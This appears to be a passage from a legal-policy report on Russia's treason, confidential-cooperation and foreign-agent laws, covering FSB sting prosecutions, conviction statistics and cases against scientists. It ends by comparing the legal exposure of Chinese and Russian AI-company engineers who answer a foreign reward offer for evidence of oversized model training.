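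The wording of both notes given here dates from July 2022 and was probably still in force at the start of 2026, since neither of the sources checked for later changes mentions one. TASS's account of the December 2024 law mentions a similarly worded exemption for participants in an armed mutiny, but no change to the one for treason. Lopashenko lists 57 articles amended in 2025, and Articles 275 to 276.1 are not among them.

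It is much harder to establish how often the exemption works. EUAA cites Ivan Pavlov, a Russian defence lawyer, who says that the authorities have dropped some treason cases but that the last known acquittal was in 1999. Some of the dropped cases may have involved people who reported themselves. Outsiders would seldom hear of one, since trials are closed and the case of someone who qualifies for the exemption may never reach court. Because acquittal is so unlikely, an insider still has a better chance with the exemption, however uncertain, than with a good defence at trial.

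### Whether Russia pays for reports

Neither exemption note provides for payment. Both apply only to people who have committed the offence, so a colleague who reports the engineer gains nothing from them. Other laws authorise payments to informants, but they are much less specific than China's 2022 Measures.

The main Russian law that allows payments to informants is the 1995 law on operational-search activity, the Russian term for covert police and intelligence work. It allows the agencies that do this work, including the FSB, to pay people who cooperate with them or help them solve crimes, and it exempts the payments from tax. The law on the FSB, also from 1995, allows the service to pay people who assist it. A colleague who reported a foreign approach could be paid under these laws. But they set no amounts, deadlines or conditions that the colleague could check beforehand, and they don't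 give the colleague a claim to a reward like the one informants have in China.

Russia is more open about rewards for other crimes. The police can publicly offer money for help with a particular case, and the 2006 counter-terrorism law provides for payments from the federal budget to people who help prevent or solve a terrorist act. The FSB sets the amounts, and the law does not cover treason or espionage. None of these laws contains a scale of payments for reporting foreign recruitment like the one China issued in 2022, and it is unclear from them how much, if anything, the FSB pays for such reports in practice.

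In the 1990s the FSB reportedly invited people whom a foreign service had already recruited to contact it and work as double agents, and said they could keep what the foreign service paid them. The Criminal Code is at least compatible with this offer, because confiscation requires a conviction and people freed under the exemption are not convicted. In China, by contrast, the security service can recover a spy's payments without a trial. For an insider who has already taken foreign money, permission to keep it could be worth far more than 100,000 yuan, and it would cost the FSB nothing.

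## FSB officers posing as foreign recruiters

The first person Russia prosecuted for confidential cooperation, Pavel Pishchulin from Penza, had been corresponding with an FSB officer. Pishchulin had worked twice for the prison service and later operated a press in a metal parts factory. He also ran the social media page of a small political movement and had convictions for inciting extremism and insulting religious believers. Mediazona reconstructed his case from the verdict and what he and his mother said.

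On 27 March 2022, a month after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Pishchulin got drunk. By his account, he found the next morning that he had looked up and called numbers for the SBU, Ukraine's security service, but nobody had answered. The Penza FSB noticed the calls. In April a man rang him, introduced himself as Serhii Stakhiv, an SBU officer, and corresponded with him for a couple of weeks before blocking him. On 4 June another man called from a Ukrainian number and also claimed to be from the SBU. Pishchulin gave him an email address. The verdict identifies the second caller as Biryuzov, an officer of the Penza FSB working under cover.

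They discussed a Ukrainian counter-offensive and armed action in Penza. Russian Life's *FSB's New Treason Trap* (2025) adds that Pishchulin proposed cross-border raids and offered to connect specialists with the Freedom of Russia Legion, a unit of Russians fighting for Ukraine. He also said he had sent Stakhiv photographs of cars near the Penza FSB building. In September he emailed what he called a plan to end the war by destroying Putin's "organized criminal group". When the replies stopped, he wrote again on 11 October, saying he knew how to destroy the government. The FSB detained him six days later, shortly after he had asked an acquaintance about joining Wagner, a mercenary company fighting on Russia's side.

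Prosecutors charged Pishchulin with attempted confidential cooperation, according to *Pavel Pishchulin is a political prisoner*, by the Russian human rights project "Political Prisoners. Memorial". An attempt fits the wording of Article 275.1 better than the completed offence, since Biryuzov did not represent a foreign state. The charge left out the exchange with Stakhiv, which took place before the article existed. In July 2024, after closed hearings, a court sentenced Pishchulin to five years in a penal colony. Memorial's page on him also lists a year of restricted freedom after release. He lost his appeal in December 2024.

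### How a message becomes an offence

Confidential cooperation is an offence even if nobody receives anything. In a sting, the FSB officer poses as the foreigner, provides the private channel and often sets the task. The target only has to believe the officer and agree. Some courts do not seem troubled that the foreigner was fictitious. One sentenced Ivan Tolpygin, from Oryol, to four years for "proactively" contacting Ukrainian intelligence, although the court's own documents confirmed that he had been writing to an FSB officer.

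*Fraudsters from the FSB* (Political Prisoners. Memorial, 2025) analyses 33 war-related prosecutions in which provocation was obvious or very likely. About half included a treason charge. Officers found many of the targets through anti-war posts, calls to Ukrainian numbers or searches for the Freedom of Russia Legion. In 2023 journalists found about ten fake Telegram bots that claimed to represent the legion and asked applicants for passport and workplace details. In 2024 two programmers reported that fake websites for the legion and a similar unit appeared at the top of results on Yandex, Russia's main search engine. Someone looking for a real foreign organisation could therefore reach the FSB without anyone approaching them.

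Officers also create evidence of what the target knew. Valentina Tagirova, a Ukrainian-born Russian citizen, had agreed under threats to photograph a square in Samara for a man calling himself Platon. He asked whether she understood what the picture was for, and when she did not, he told her that an associate would start a fire there during a rally. Memorial argues that a real foreign agent would gain nothing from explaining this, but that the explanation helps a prosecutor prove intent.

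Money can also help the prosecution. Someone posing as an SBU officer promised Valeria Zotova, a 20-year-old warehouse worker in Yaroslavl, $2,000 to set fire to a local government building. Memorial suspects that officers sometimes offer money to make a political opponent look greedy. Someone who answers a public reward offer has already given officers evidence of a financial motive.

Backing out after agreeing to a recruiter's request seldom helps defendants. Zotova's messages show that she decided to pose outside the building with petrol bombs and send the photographs as false proof that she had done the job, but the court gave her six years for attempting a terrorist act. Artem Basyrov, a student in Kemerovo, obtained a passport on the instructions of a supposed legion representative but never filled in the application form he was sent. He told investigators he had dropped the idea, but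 a court sentenced him to three and a half years.

Suspecting a sting is no defence either. Pishchulin said he had thought Stakhiv was an FSB agent and had tested the next caller by mentioning him. Veronika Netunaeva, a legal consultant for the city government of Uglich, also suspected a trap but wanted to be sure. She refused the money but sent photographs and coordinates of a hydroelectric power station, which she said were publicly available. She was sentenced to six years.

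The person collecting the evidence may be someone the target trusts, so an insider who avoids strangers online could still face this kind of sting from a colleague. Zotova's new friend "Karina" found her a car for the arson and later testified against her as a secret witness. Petr Opalnik, a construction worker, had told his stepson, who faced conscription, that he might need to surrender at the front. The stepson returned with a hidden camera and persuaded Opalnik to share a Polish phone number as a possible contact for Ukrainian forces. Opalnik received eight years for confidential cooperation and for organising an attempt to surrender.

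Not all targets are accused of contacting Ukraine. Russian Life mentions people accused over contact with the Latvian embassy and a Norwegian consulate, and a St Petersburg businessman who allegedly wanted to work confidentially with China. Its account does not show whether officers posed as foreigners in those cases.

### The ban on provocation

Russia's law on operational-search activity, which allows the FSB to pay informants, also bans officers from directly or indirectly inciting, persuading or encouraging anyone to break the law (Article 5). But it permits an "operational experiment", in which officers set up a situation and watch what a suspect does. The legality of a sting therefore depends on whether the target already intended to commit the offence, and the officers who ran the sting supply most of the evidence of that intent.

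The court in Pishchulin's case ruled that there was no provocation because the FSB already had information that he was trying to establish relations with the SBU. The authorities have a reasonable argument, since he had called the SBU before anyone called him, he proposed violence, and he wrote his last message after the officers had stopped replying.

However, the call in March went unanswered, and Biryuzov started the correspondence for which the court convicted Pishchulin. Nobody has publicly established who Stakhiv was. If he was another officer, some of the FSB's earlier information came from its own first attempt. Memorial objects that the prosecution punished an intention to communicate, without demonstrable harm to national security. The inquiry about Wagner makes it hard to tell how serious Pishchulin's plans were.

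Yevgeny Smirnov, the defence lawyer from Department One (also translated as First Department), says that regional case files describe such operations openly. *Majority of Treason Cases in Russia Result of Provocations by FSB* (Goble, 2026) summarises his account of the usual wording, in which surveillance reveals sympathy for a hostile ideology, officers then conduct an "operational experiment", and the person agrees to a task against Russia's security. This wording implies that the officers only revealed an existing danger. Smirnov counters that the security services incite people to do what they are then imprisoned for.

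Courts rarely look closely at whether the recruiter was an FSB officer, according to Memorial. In Tagirova's case, an FSB officer told a witness on the evening of 17 April that the arrest would happen the next day. "Platon" told Tagirova where to leave the materials for the fire only after that conversation. The judges did not investigate how the officer could have known. Most verdicts in the 33 cases rely on confessions from the first interrogation, and many defendants say officers extracted these through threats or torture. The officers reply that they followed the law and that any injuries came from resisting arrest.

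Defendants have also lost some arguments based on international law. In Resolution No. 33 (2025), the Supreme Court withdrew its 2013 guidance on applying the European Convention on Human Rights, because the treaty no longer binds Russia. In several other rulings it replaced the Convention's article on fair trials with Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant also guarantees a fair trial, but a lawyer who objects to a sting can no longer rely on the 2013 guidance.

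The FSB presents convictions to the public as successes against foreign enemies. In September 2026, the newspaper Izvestia carried an FSB announcement about a dual Russian-Canadian citizen who was convicted of treason in the northern region of Komi and had supposedly acted in the interests of Western countries. Smirnov thinks officers have a more personal motive, because treason cases now help their careers. If he is right, an officer who receives a hesitant reply has a reason to keep the conversation going.

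### Counting the cases

Russia publishes no full statistics on these prosecutions, so most figures come from First Department and Parubets Analytics. The analytical website Re: Russia collected the figures for 2023, and The Insider's *Russia's Supreme Court reports 460% increase in treason convictions over two years* gives the official figures. The count of cases opened and the 20 percent rise come from Настоящее Время's *в России в первом квартале 2026 года число дел о госизмене выросло* (2026). Radio Svoboda (2026) reported the September study of the first half of 2026. BlackSeaNews (2026) repeats a Moscow Times article that gives the totals for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026.

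In the table, "all four articles" means treason, espionage, confidential cooperation and aiding the enemy.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | New cases in courts of first instance: 63 for treason and 7 for confidential cooperation | 2023 |
| 94 | "Traitors" whom the FSB says it detained | 2023 |
| 39, then 145, then 219 | People convicted of treason alone, in official data | 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
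| More than 1,500 | Cases the FSB opened under all four articles | 24 February 2022 to about June 2026 |
| 458 | Sentences under all four articles, covering 478 people | 2025 |
| 20 percent | Rise in treason cases reaching court, compared with 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| 284 | People convicted under all four articles | First half of 2026 |
| 459 | Sentences under all four articles, covering 487 people | January to September 2026 |

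Comparing 70 with 458 exaggerates the growth, because 70 is the number of new cases and 458 is the number of sentences. JURIST's *Russia opens unprecedented number of treason cases in 2023* (2023) reports 37 guilty verdicts for 2023, which is a closer comparison, although the count for 2025 covers more offences. The official treason figures are the most consistent series, and they rose more than fivefold in two years.

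The official totals, however, are much lower than First Department's. For 2025, the Supreme Court reported 262 convictions (219 for treason, 14 for espionage and 29 for cooperation with foreigners), while First Department counted 478 people. The group's founder, Ivan Pavlov, believes that officials roughly halve the numbers because so many serious crimes against the state embarrass it. Different counting methods could also explain much of the gap. NeMoskva (2026) reports that at least 166 of the 478 also faced terrorism charges, and the official data may list some of them under terrorism.

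A lower figure of 468 people for 2025 also circulates. The Insider's *Russia sets record for espionage and treason convictions in 2025* reported this count, which was made in December, before the year ended.

Courts convicted 284 people in the first half of 2026, more than the 170 convicted between 1997 and 2021. The average prison term for the 284 was 15 years and eight months. The researchers have found at least 1,372 convictions and no acquittals since the invasion.

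Sentences are still rising, with a record 186 between July and September 2026, but new cases may have levelled off. Courts received 149 in the first quarter, 202 in the second and 191 in the third. The *Barometer of Repression* (2026), published by Political Prisoners. Memorial, puts politically motivated prosecutions inside Russia's recognised borders at a steady 500 or so victims a quarter, so the rise in sentences does not mean that political repression is growing overall.

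The charge used against Pishchulin, confidential cooperation, has become rare. In the three years to September 2025, courts received 101 such cases and convicted 82 people. Of the 203 people convicted under the four articles between July and September 2026, three were convicted of confidential cooperation and 183 of treason. Настоящее Время has reported that treason charges are replacing cooperation charges on a large scale. Someone who wrote the same emails today might therefore face a minimum sentence of 12 years instead of three.

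### How many cases begin with a sting

The share of cases that began with a sting is unknown. In 2025 Smirnov estimated that more than half of confidential cooperation cases follow a script in which agents pose online as allies of people with anti-war views. By April 2026 he was saying that most treason cases also resulted from provocation. He defends people in such cases and knows the files better than most outsiders do, but he has not published a count that others could check.

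Memorial's 33 cases do not show the share, because its researchers chose them as clear examples. About half included a treason charge, and those make up little more than 1 percent of the 1,372 convictions. Memorial says there are many more cases, but secrecy makes them hard to find. Courts withheld the names of 167 of the 203 people convicted between July and September 2026.

The mix of defendants is another reason not to apply one estimate to every case. At least 73 of the people convicted in the first half of 2026 were Ukrainian nationals, according to *Number of 'high treason' and 'espionage' cases this year exceeds total*, by "Political Prisoners. Memorial". Russian forces had detained more than half of the identified Ukrainians in occupied territory, so an estimate drawn from online correspondence inside Russia may not fit them.

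### Scientists accused over their work

Few of the people in these cases seem to have had access to valuable secrets. The 219 people officially convicted of treason in 2025 included five civil servants and 12 military personnel, and a quarter of the 219 were aged 18 to 24. Pavlov, in *Russia's Potemkin "treason" industry*, argues that the intelligence agencies pursue scientists, journalists and ordinary professionals while overlooking traitors in the bureaucracy and the armed forces, where the state keeps its secrets. The official categories do not show how many of the others worked in defence companies or research institutes.

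The closest evidence on how Russia treats researchers comes from its prosecutions of scientists who study hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). Re: Russia counts 11 arrests between 2015 and the end of 2023. Three of those arrested worked at the Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, including its director. After the third arrest there, colleagues protested in an open letter that "any article or report can become a reason for charges of treason". Scientific contacts with foreigners had also led to prosecutions.

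These scientists could attract suspicion without answering a recruiter, real or invented. Publishing papers and talking to colleagues abroad are normal parts of a researcher's job, so a scientist cannot avoid the risk by ignoring offers of money. Gennady Kravtsov was convicted of treason for sending his CV to Sweden in a job application, though an appeal court cut his sentence from 14 years to six.

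Pavlov links the hypersonics arrests to Putin's claim that Russia leads the world in the technology. Some experts doubt the claim, but a security service that accepts it has a reason to treat any exchange with foreigners as a loss. The authorities may have evidence that some of these scientists disclosed real secrets, but the trials are closed, so outsiders cannot compare it with the published work.

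The accused include elderly and seriously ill scientists. A court sentenced the 71-year-old physicist Golubkin to 12 years, and another convicted the 81-year-old hypersonics specialist Valery Zvegintsev in the first half of 2026. Officers took the physicist Dmitry Kolker, who had stage four cancer, from a hospital in Novosibirsk to Moscow's Lefortovo prison, and he died three days later.

Around the start of 2024, Re: Russia found that publicity had once helped some defendants, but that by then those who pleaded guilty and kept quiet seemed to receive shorter sentences. It also reported that courts had stopped giving sentences below the legal minimum since the invasion. Official data for 2025 suggest that courts are doing so again, at least sometimes. That year 29 people received five to ten years for treason, though some of them may have been minors or convicted only of an attempt.

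Defendants who plead guilty can still receive long sentences. Mediazona's *Treason mill* (2026) describes the trial of Darya Shipacheva, a 35-year-old science journalist who admitted treason and cooperated with investigators. In July 2026 a Moscow court sentenced her to 12 years, as the prosecution had requested, and fined her 300,000 roubles. The authorities never made the charges public, so other science journalists cannot tell which contacts or articles to avoid.

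## Russia's foreign-agent law

A Russian who takes foreign money without helping any activity against Russia's security does not commit treason, but may still be put on a public register of foreign agents. Under Russian law, a foreign agent is a person or organization that the Justice Ministry has listed as being under foreign influence. The listing brings special duties and bans. Russians understand the term to mean "spy" or "traitor", according to Human Rights Watch (2022), although the ministry can list someone without a court finding that they did anything wrong.

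The first foreign-agent law, in 2012, applied only to registered organisations. Amendments gradually extended it to media outlets and individuals. On 14 July 2022, Putin signed Federal Law No. 255-FZ, which replaced the earlier rules with a single, broader scheme from 1 December. He signed the law creating the offence of confidential cooperation on the same day.

### Influence without payment

The ministry can list someone who has received foreign support or is otherwise under foreign influence, and who carries out an activity named in the law. In ICNL's English translation, *On Control over Activities of Persons Under Foreign Influence*, support includes money, property and scientific or technical help. Influence includes "coercion, persuasion and/or other means", so a conversation could count as influence.

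The influence can also be indirect, because foreign sources include Russians who receive foreign money and anyone under the influence of another foreign source. If a foreigner persuades one Russian researcher, who then persuades a second, the second could also count as under foreign influence.

The deputy justice minister, Oleg Sviridenko, said that only 4 percent of the people and groups listed as foreign agents in 2025 had received foreign funding, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma tightens rules for foreign agents* (2026). The human rights group OVD-Info counted 178 people and 37 organisations listed that year, so 4 percent would be about nine of them.

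The activities that can lead to listing are:

- political activity;
- purposefully gathering military or military-technical information that foreigners could use against Russia's security;
- helping to carry out decisions of foreign state bodies, or of international organisations to which Russia does not belong, if the decisions are directed against Russia's security;
- publishing material for an unlimited audience, or helping to create it;
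- financing these activities, or drawing other people into them.

Scientific work does not count as political activity unless it conflicts with Russia's national interests. But this exception does not cover publishing, so a scientist with a public blog meets one of the two conditions. Under the definition, the foreign support need not have funded the blog.

Legislators added the ground on foreign decisions in April 2025 (The Moscow Times, *Putin Signs Law Expanding Criteria for ‘Foreign Agent’ Designations*, 2025). Someone who helped a foreign inspectorate investigate an undeclared Russian data centre could be listed as a foreign agent on this ground, even though Article 284.3 of the Criminal Code would probably not apply.

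### What listing does to a career

The Justice Ministry decides whom to list, and the status takes effect the day after it publishes the name. The person can challenge the listing in court only afterwards and must obey the rules in the meantime. The law also requires anyone who intends to act as a foreign agent to apply for registration before they start.

Listed people must label what they publish, tell their employees about their status, and report their activities every six months and their foreign funding every quarter. They may not hold public office, teach in state institutions, bid for state contracts or receive state funding. Officials may also refuse them clearance for state secrets, and they may not operate or protect important parts of Russia's critical information infrastructure. These last two rules could matter more for technical staff. State-controlled companies cannot be listed,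 but the law does not exempt their employees.

A December 2024 law also restricts foreign agents' income. Rent, royalties, dividends, bank interest and the proceeds of selling property or vehicles must go into a special rouble account. The state can collect what it is owed from this account, and the government decides what else the money may be used for. Foreign agents can withdraw the balance after leaving the register. The restriction does not cover ordinary wages.

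The rules have become stricter several times since then.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | New grounds for listing; ban on public educational work extended from work with minors to work with all ages |
| June 2025 | Trials in absentia for administrative offences committed abroad; fines of up to 50,000 roubles for individuals who do not label their material |
| October 2025 | Criminal charges possible after one administrative offence instead of two |
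| June 2026 | Bill requiring banks to hand over account information within three working days, banning listed people from placing social advertising, and generally imposing a one-year wait after a failed request to leave the register |

The lower house approved the 2026 bill on 9 June. According to ICNL's *Amendments to Russia’s Foreign Agents Legislation*, the banking rules take effect 180 days after official publication, so they could not apply before December 2026.

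One way to get off the foreign-agent register is to return the foreign money within three months of being listed, provided the person has not received other foreign help. This works for a grant from a known foundation, but someone who sold documents to a foreign government would create a record of the payment by returning it.

### Article 330.1

Article 330.1 of the Criminal Code punishes people who evade their duties under the foreign-agent law. Someone who fails to register or breaks the rules ordinarily faces an administrative penalty first. If they offend again, they can go to prison for up to two years, according to EUAA's *Foreign agents*.

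Until October 2025, prosecutors needed two administrative offences within a year before they could bring a criminal case. Since 26 October, one has been enough, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law amending Article 330.1 of Criminal Code clarifying foreign agents liability*. Lawmakers justified the change by citing widespread noncompliance, The Moscow Times reported. Nezavisimaya Gazeta (2025) reported that the government's commentary focused more narrowly on some offenders who had escaped prosecution because, for technical reasons, they had no record of an administrative penalty.

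Prosecutors were already using the article more often. At least 32 people had faced charges under it by 9 December 2024, and 29 of those cases had begun that year. A human rights defender told EUAA in October 2025 that 25 to 30 percent of listed people faced criminal charges of some kind.

People who gather military or military-technical information for a foreign source receive no such warning. Their first failure to register is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, as OVD-Info explained in 2021. Legislators introduced this rule in December 2020. Accounts of the October 2025 amendment mention no change to it.

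The foreign source must have encouraged the person to gather the information. Meduza's *A new kind of ‘foreign agent’* (2021) notes that the encouragement can be money, logistical help or some other incentive, and that the law left the courts to define these terms. A foreign reward offer would seem to qualify, because its purpose is to encourage people to supply information.

### The FSB's list of unclassified information

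The FSB decides which military information triggers the duty to register. On 28 September 2021 it approved a list of 60 items. The Associated Press stressed in *Russia lists topics that other states shouldn't know about* (2021) that all of them are "not state secrets". The examples in Current Time's *Non-Classified Information That Could Make You A 'Foreign Agent' In Russia* include forecasts of the military and political situation (item 1), the location, weapons and size of the armed forces (item 3), morale among the troops (item 14), and problems that hinder the development of Roscosmos, the state space corporation (item 37).

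The FSB's draft made exceptions for some public information, including the technical details of military equipment and the results of the space industry. It covered information under the other items even if it was public. A revised list took effect on 1 December 2022. Meduza's *FSB expands list of non-classified information* (2022) reports that the revision added the movement of military personnel, construction work in progress and the organisations that transport weapons.

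The list clearly extends to defence research, including experimental weapons and how weapons are made. In the translation that Gizmodo quotes, it also includes "new technologies, materials, components" that improve Roscosmos products. None of the items quoted in these accounts is about computing or AI as such, and the law would not allow a general item on either, because it limits the list to military and military-technical activities.

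Whether the list covers information about a computer system therefore depends on how the system is used. Unclassified details of software that guides a missile would probably be on the list, while the electricity records of a commercial data centre probably would not. If the data centre also trained models for the armed forces, its records could become military-technical information. The FSB can rewrite the list by its own order, as it did in 2022.

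The order describes information that can make someone a foreign agent if a foreign source is involved. It does not ban discussion of these subjects, although some news headlines reported a ban. The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Public Discussions of Army Strategy, Troop Morale, Mobilization* (2022) reports that in December 2022 the human rights lawyer Pavel Chikov warned against alarmism and wrote that nobody knew of a case in which the authorities had applied the list. Some lawyers thought the order bound only members of the security services.

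People began to censor themselves before any known prosecution. Katya Pavlushchenko, who blogged about spaceflight, stopped covering the Russian programme. Soldiers' Mothers of St Petersburg, a group that helped conscripts, stopped collecting reports of abuse in the army. The media lawyer Fedor Kravchenko told OVD-Info that the wording could cover a conscript who complains in a family chat that someone stole his footcloth. Kravchenko did not expect the state to pursue conscripts, but he thought the list would make it easier to punish a journalist or blogger whom officials disliked.

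### A researcher paid for unclassified work

If a foreign research centre pays a researcher in Moscow $3,000 for a report based on unclassified material, the payment is foreign support under Law No. 255-FZ. The legal consequences depend on the report's subject, whether the researcher publishes anything, and what the centre wants the report for.

| What the researcher does | Likely legal result | Maximum prison term |
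|---|---|---|
| Sends a report on civilian technology privately | Probably no ground for listing | None |
| Also writes about the subject online | Listing as a foreign agent | Two years, but only after an earlier administrative offence |
| Gathers information on the FSB's list without registering | Article 330.1 | Five years |
| Secretly agrees to help the centre in activity knowingly directed against Russia's security | Confidential cooperation | Eight years |
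| Supplies a report that helps such activity | Treason | Life |

Treason by assistance does not require a state secret, so the same report could be harmless or treasonable depending on who receives it. The researcher may not know who will read it. If the FSB links the centre to a foreign intelligence service, what looked like ordinary consulting can become treason, the most serious crime in the table.

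A cautious researcher might register before starting, which would remove the risk of prosecution for failing to register. It would also make a charge of confidential cooperation harder to prove, because the researcher would have declared the relationship to the Justice Ministry. However, treason does not have to be secret, and the foreign-agent law does not exempt registered people from the treason article.

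Gathering military information is a ground for listing someone as a foreign agent only if there are no signs of treason or espionage. If investigators see such signs, they can treat the case as treason whether or not the researcher has registered. Unlike the ground added in April 2025, the clause on military information does not mention confidential cooperation, so it seems to allow a charge of confidential cooperation alongside one under Article 330.1.

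Registration might even help the prosecution, because the researcher's quarterly reports would identify the foreign client and the sums received. An application for registration also would not easily qualify for the exemption from treason charges, because the researcher would be stating an intention to go ahead with the work.

The state can also learn about the work from the researcher's employer. A June 2025 law, *О внесении изменений в статьи 7.1 и 16 Федерального закона*, requires research organisations, including private ones, to enter planned work with foreign participants in a state information system. These records would make an undeclared contract easier to notice.

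### The comparison with the American act

Russian officials defend the law by comparing it with the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, and Putin has called the Russian version more liberal. His claim has some merit on prison terms, since the American act allows up to five years for wilful violations, while most offences under Article 330.1 carry no more than two.

The two laws apply to different people, though. Under the American act, an agent must act at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. The Russian law requires only support or influence, and according to Sviridenko's figures, most of the people it has been applied to received no foreign money. The American act also exempts people whose work is purely academic or scientific. It does not bar registered agents from teaching or require them to put their royalties in a restricted account.

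The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against Russia twice over its foreign-agent legislation. In 2022 it found that the restrictions under the 2012 law were neither properly prescribed by law nor necessary in a democratic society, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In October 2024, in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia*, it found the legislation overly broad and its application unpredictable. Russia had left the Council of Europe before the second ruling, and its legislators have repeatedly tightened the law since.

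### How much the law adds for an insider

The foreign-agent law's threat of five years in prison adds little deterrence for an insider who already risks at least 12 years for treason. The law matters more for the people an insider might turn to for help. A journalist, campaign group or academic who would never approach a foreign intelligence service might still collect evidence about a secret project, and the Justice Ministry can list them as foreign agents without a trial or proof of payment. Since April 2025, it can list someone solely for encouraging colleagues to gather military information for a foreign reward.

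Foreign-agent status also isolates people and groups. Soldiers' Mothers of St Petersburg had that status in 2014 and 2015. Its head, Oksana Paramonova, recalled that commanders effectively forbade military units to respond to the group. She expected soldiers to avoid listed individuals too, because their superiors would warn them that contact could lead to a treason charge.

The law encourages reports but does not pay for them. Any individual can tell the Justice Ministry that a listed person has broken the rules, and the ministry must then inspect immediately. If the suspect is not yet on the register, the law requires an inspection only when the information comes from a state body, a political party, a national news outlet or a similar organisation. Someone who suspects an unlisted colleague would therefore do better to report to the FSB.

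The FSB also has a reason to keep such an insider off the register. Listing would warn the insider and the foreign government, and the insider could lose the clearance that made them worth recruiting. An officer who hopes to build a treason case or run a sting would gain more by leaving the insider in place.

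## An AI company employee who answers a foreign reward offer

Suppose a Chinese citizen works as an engineer at a private AI company in Hangzhou, has no security clearance, and has never done classified work. A foreign ministry has promised several million dollars for proof that China is training a model above a limit that other states have agreed on, and the engineer suspects that a cluster at work is being used for this. A Russian engineer at a private company in Moscow has the same suspicion about a Russian cluster. Each engineer reads the offer, writes to the ministry, sends it some public facts, later sends internal records of computing use, and takes the money. Neither country has joined an AI agreement yet.

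The legal texts are the only basis for judging what these two people would face. The cases of Zhang, Ma and Pishchulin are a rough guide at best, because none of them was an AI employee who answered a public reward offer.

### Five steps in China

The Counter-Espionage Law does not make it an offence to read such an offer. But Article 36, in China Daily's translation, lets the authorities order internet companies to remove online information that involves espionage and to keep the relevant records. The law does not specify whether those records include the names of people who opened the page.

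Making contact is riskier, and the added risk depends on who makes the offer. If it were the CIA, a first message could count as "going over to" a spy organisation, which can bring 15 days' detention and a fine without a trial. If the CIA then asked for something and the engineer agreed, prosecutors could charge the engineer under Article 110 of the Criminal Law with accepting a mission from a spy organisation, which ordinarily carries ten years to life in prison.

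A foreign ministry may not count as a spy organisation. China Daily (2015) said the term mainly covers bodies that foreign governments set up to turn Chinese officials and citizens against China, infiltrate its institutions, and steal or buy its secrets. A foreign ministry does many other things, but its reward office exists to buy information from insiders, and the MSS decides which bodies count. Prosecutors would also have to show that the engineer accepted a mission. A public advertisement hardly gives anyone a mission, but a reply such as "I can get the power records" might count as accepting one.

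The engineer then sends three public documents: a notice approving a new substation, a tender for cooling equipment, and a job advertisement for people who can run large clusters. None of them is a state secret or intelligence by itself, but the engineer has also told the buyer that all three belong to one project, a connection nobody has published.

Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China* (2026) reports an MSS warning about this kind of combination, described as "jigsaw-style" intelligence gathering. In one of the ministry's examples, circuit board layouts and chip models displayed at an electronics exhibition reveal how fast an electronic warfare system can process signals. If a secrecy department found that the link between the engineer's three documents was unpublished and concerned national security, Article 111 could apply. An ordinary case involving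 intelligence carries up to five years in prison.

Internal records of how many chips ran on which days and how much power they drew are much more dangerous to send. Nobody has marked them secret, but a secrecy department can decide after the disclosure that they were intelligence or even a state secret. The offer itself weakens the defense that a private company's electricity figures have nothing to do with national security. An engineer who has read that a foreign government will pay millions of dollars for such figures will find it hard to claim that they could not have known the figures mattered.

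Supplying better evidence also makes the employee's sentence heavier, because punishment under Article 111 rises with the damage, and proof strong enough to earn the reward could bring sanctions on China or a diplomatic crisis. A useless file might lead to a year or two in prison, while conclusive records could lead to ten years to life, or to death in the gravest cases. Prosecutors can also fall back on Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law, which since 2021 has punished people who supply trade secrets to foreign bodies with up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. It requires no link to national security.

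Taking the money adds no further offence under Article 111. It mainly makes the engineer easier to catch, because officers can look up a suspect's assets under Article 29 of the Counter-Espionage Law. If they treated the case as too minor for a court, the fine would be one to five times the gain, so a $5 million reward could cost the engineer up to $25 million on top of the reward itself. But a case involving that much money is unlikely to be treated as minor, and a court can confiscate all of a convicted spy's property. Relatives who knowingly hide the money are also at risk. Under Article 60, in China Daily's translation, anyone who knowingly hides money gained from espionage faces up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, or prosecution if the act amounts to a crime.

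### The same steps in Russia

Reading an offer is not a crime under Russia's treason articles either, but the Russian engineer cannot be sure who wrote it. A fake reward page could rank as high in search results as the fake Freedom of Russia Legion websites did.

A private reply could count as confidential cooperation, which carries three to eight years in prison. The engineer's best defence would be that looking for an oversized training run is not activity directed against Russia's security. No Russian law defines Russia's security, so the court would have wide discretion to reject this defence. If an FSB officer had written the offer, prosecutors could still charge the engineer with an attempt, as they did with Pishchulin.

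If the three public documents count as help, sending them is treason by assistance, which carries a minimum sentence of 12 years. The clause's wording would allow a prosecutor to charge someone for sending a tender notice to a foreign ministry, but that would be an unusual use of it. EUAA cites figures from the lawyers' group Department One, which found that at least 18 people were charged with assisting the enemy between February 2022 and December 2024, mostly for transferring money. Courts had convicted 15 of them. Siding with the enemy accounted for 59 percent of treason cases in the same period.

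Providing the internal records could also count as assistance, or as disclosure of a state secret if the authorities later certified the records as secret. The sentence would still be 12 to 20 years or life. A judge could choose a longer term within that range because of the records, but the Russian engineer already faces at least 12 years for providing public documents, which might bring the Chinese engineer no punishment.

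Treason does not require payment. If money does change hands, the authorities can trace it, because Russian banks must report suspicious activity to Rosfinmonitoring, the state's financial intelligence unit, and EUAA notes that the unit shares its data with the security services.

Russia's exemption for treason is also hard to use after a single sale. It depends on preventing further damage, and an engineer who has already sent one conclusive set of records may have none left to prevent, unless the FSB wants to use the contact to deceive the buyer.

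The table is an analysis of legal texts, not a record of actual sentences, and it assumes that the payer is a foreign ministry.

| Step | Country | Provision that could apply | Uncertain element | Likely penalty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the offer | China | None | Whether internet companies record who reads it | None |
| Reading the offer | Russia | None | Whether the page is genuine | None |
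| Making contact | China | "Going over to" a spy organisation, or accepting a mission under Article 110 | Whether the reward office is a spy organisation | None if it is not; otherwise from a warning or 15 days' detention up to life |
| Making contact | Russia | Confidential cooperation, Article 275.1 | Whether the ministry's activity is directed against Russia's security | Three to eight years |
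| Sending public facts | China | Article 111 | Whether the selection reveals something unpublished | None, or up to five years |
| Sending public facts | Russia | Treason by assistance, Article 275 | Whether public facts help activity against Russia's security | None if they do not; otherwise 12 to 20 years, or life |
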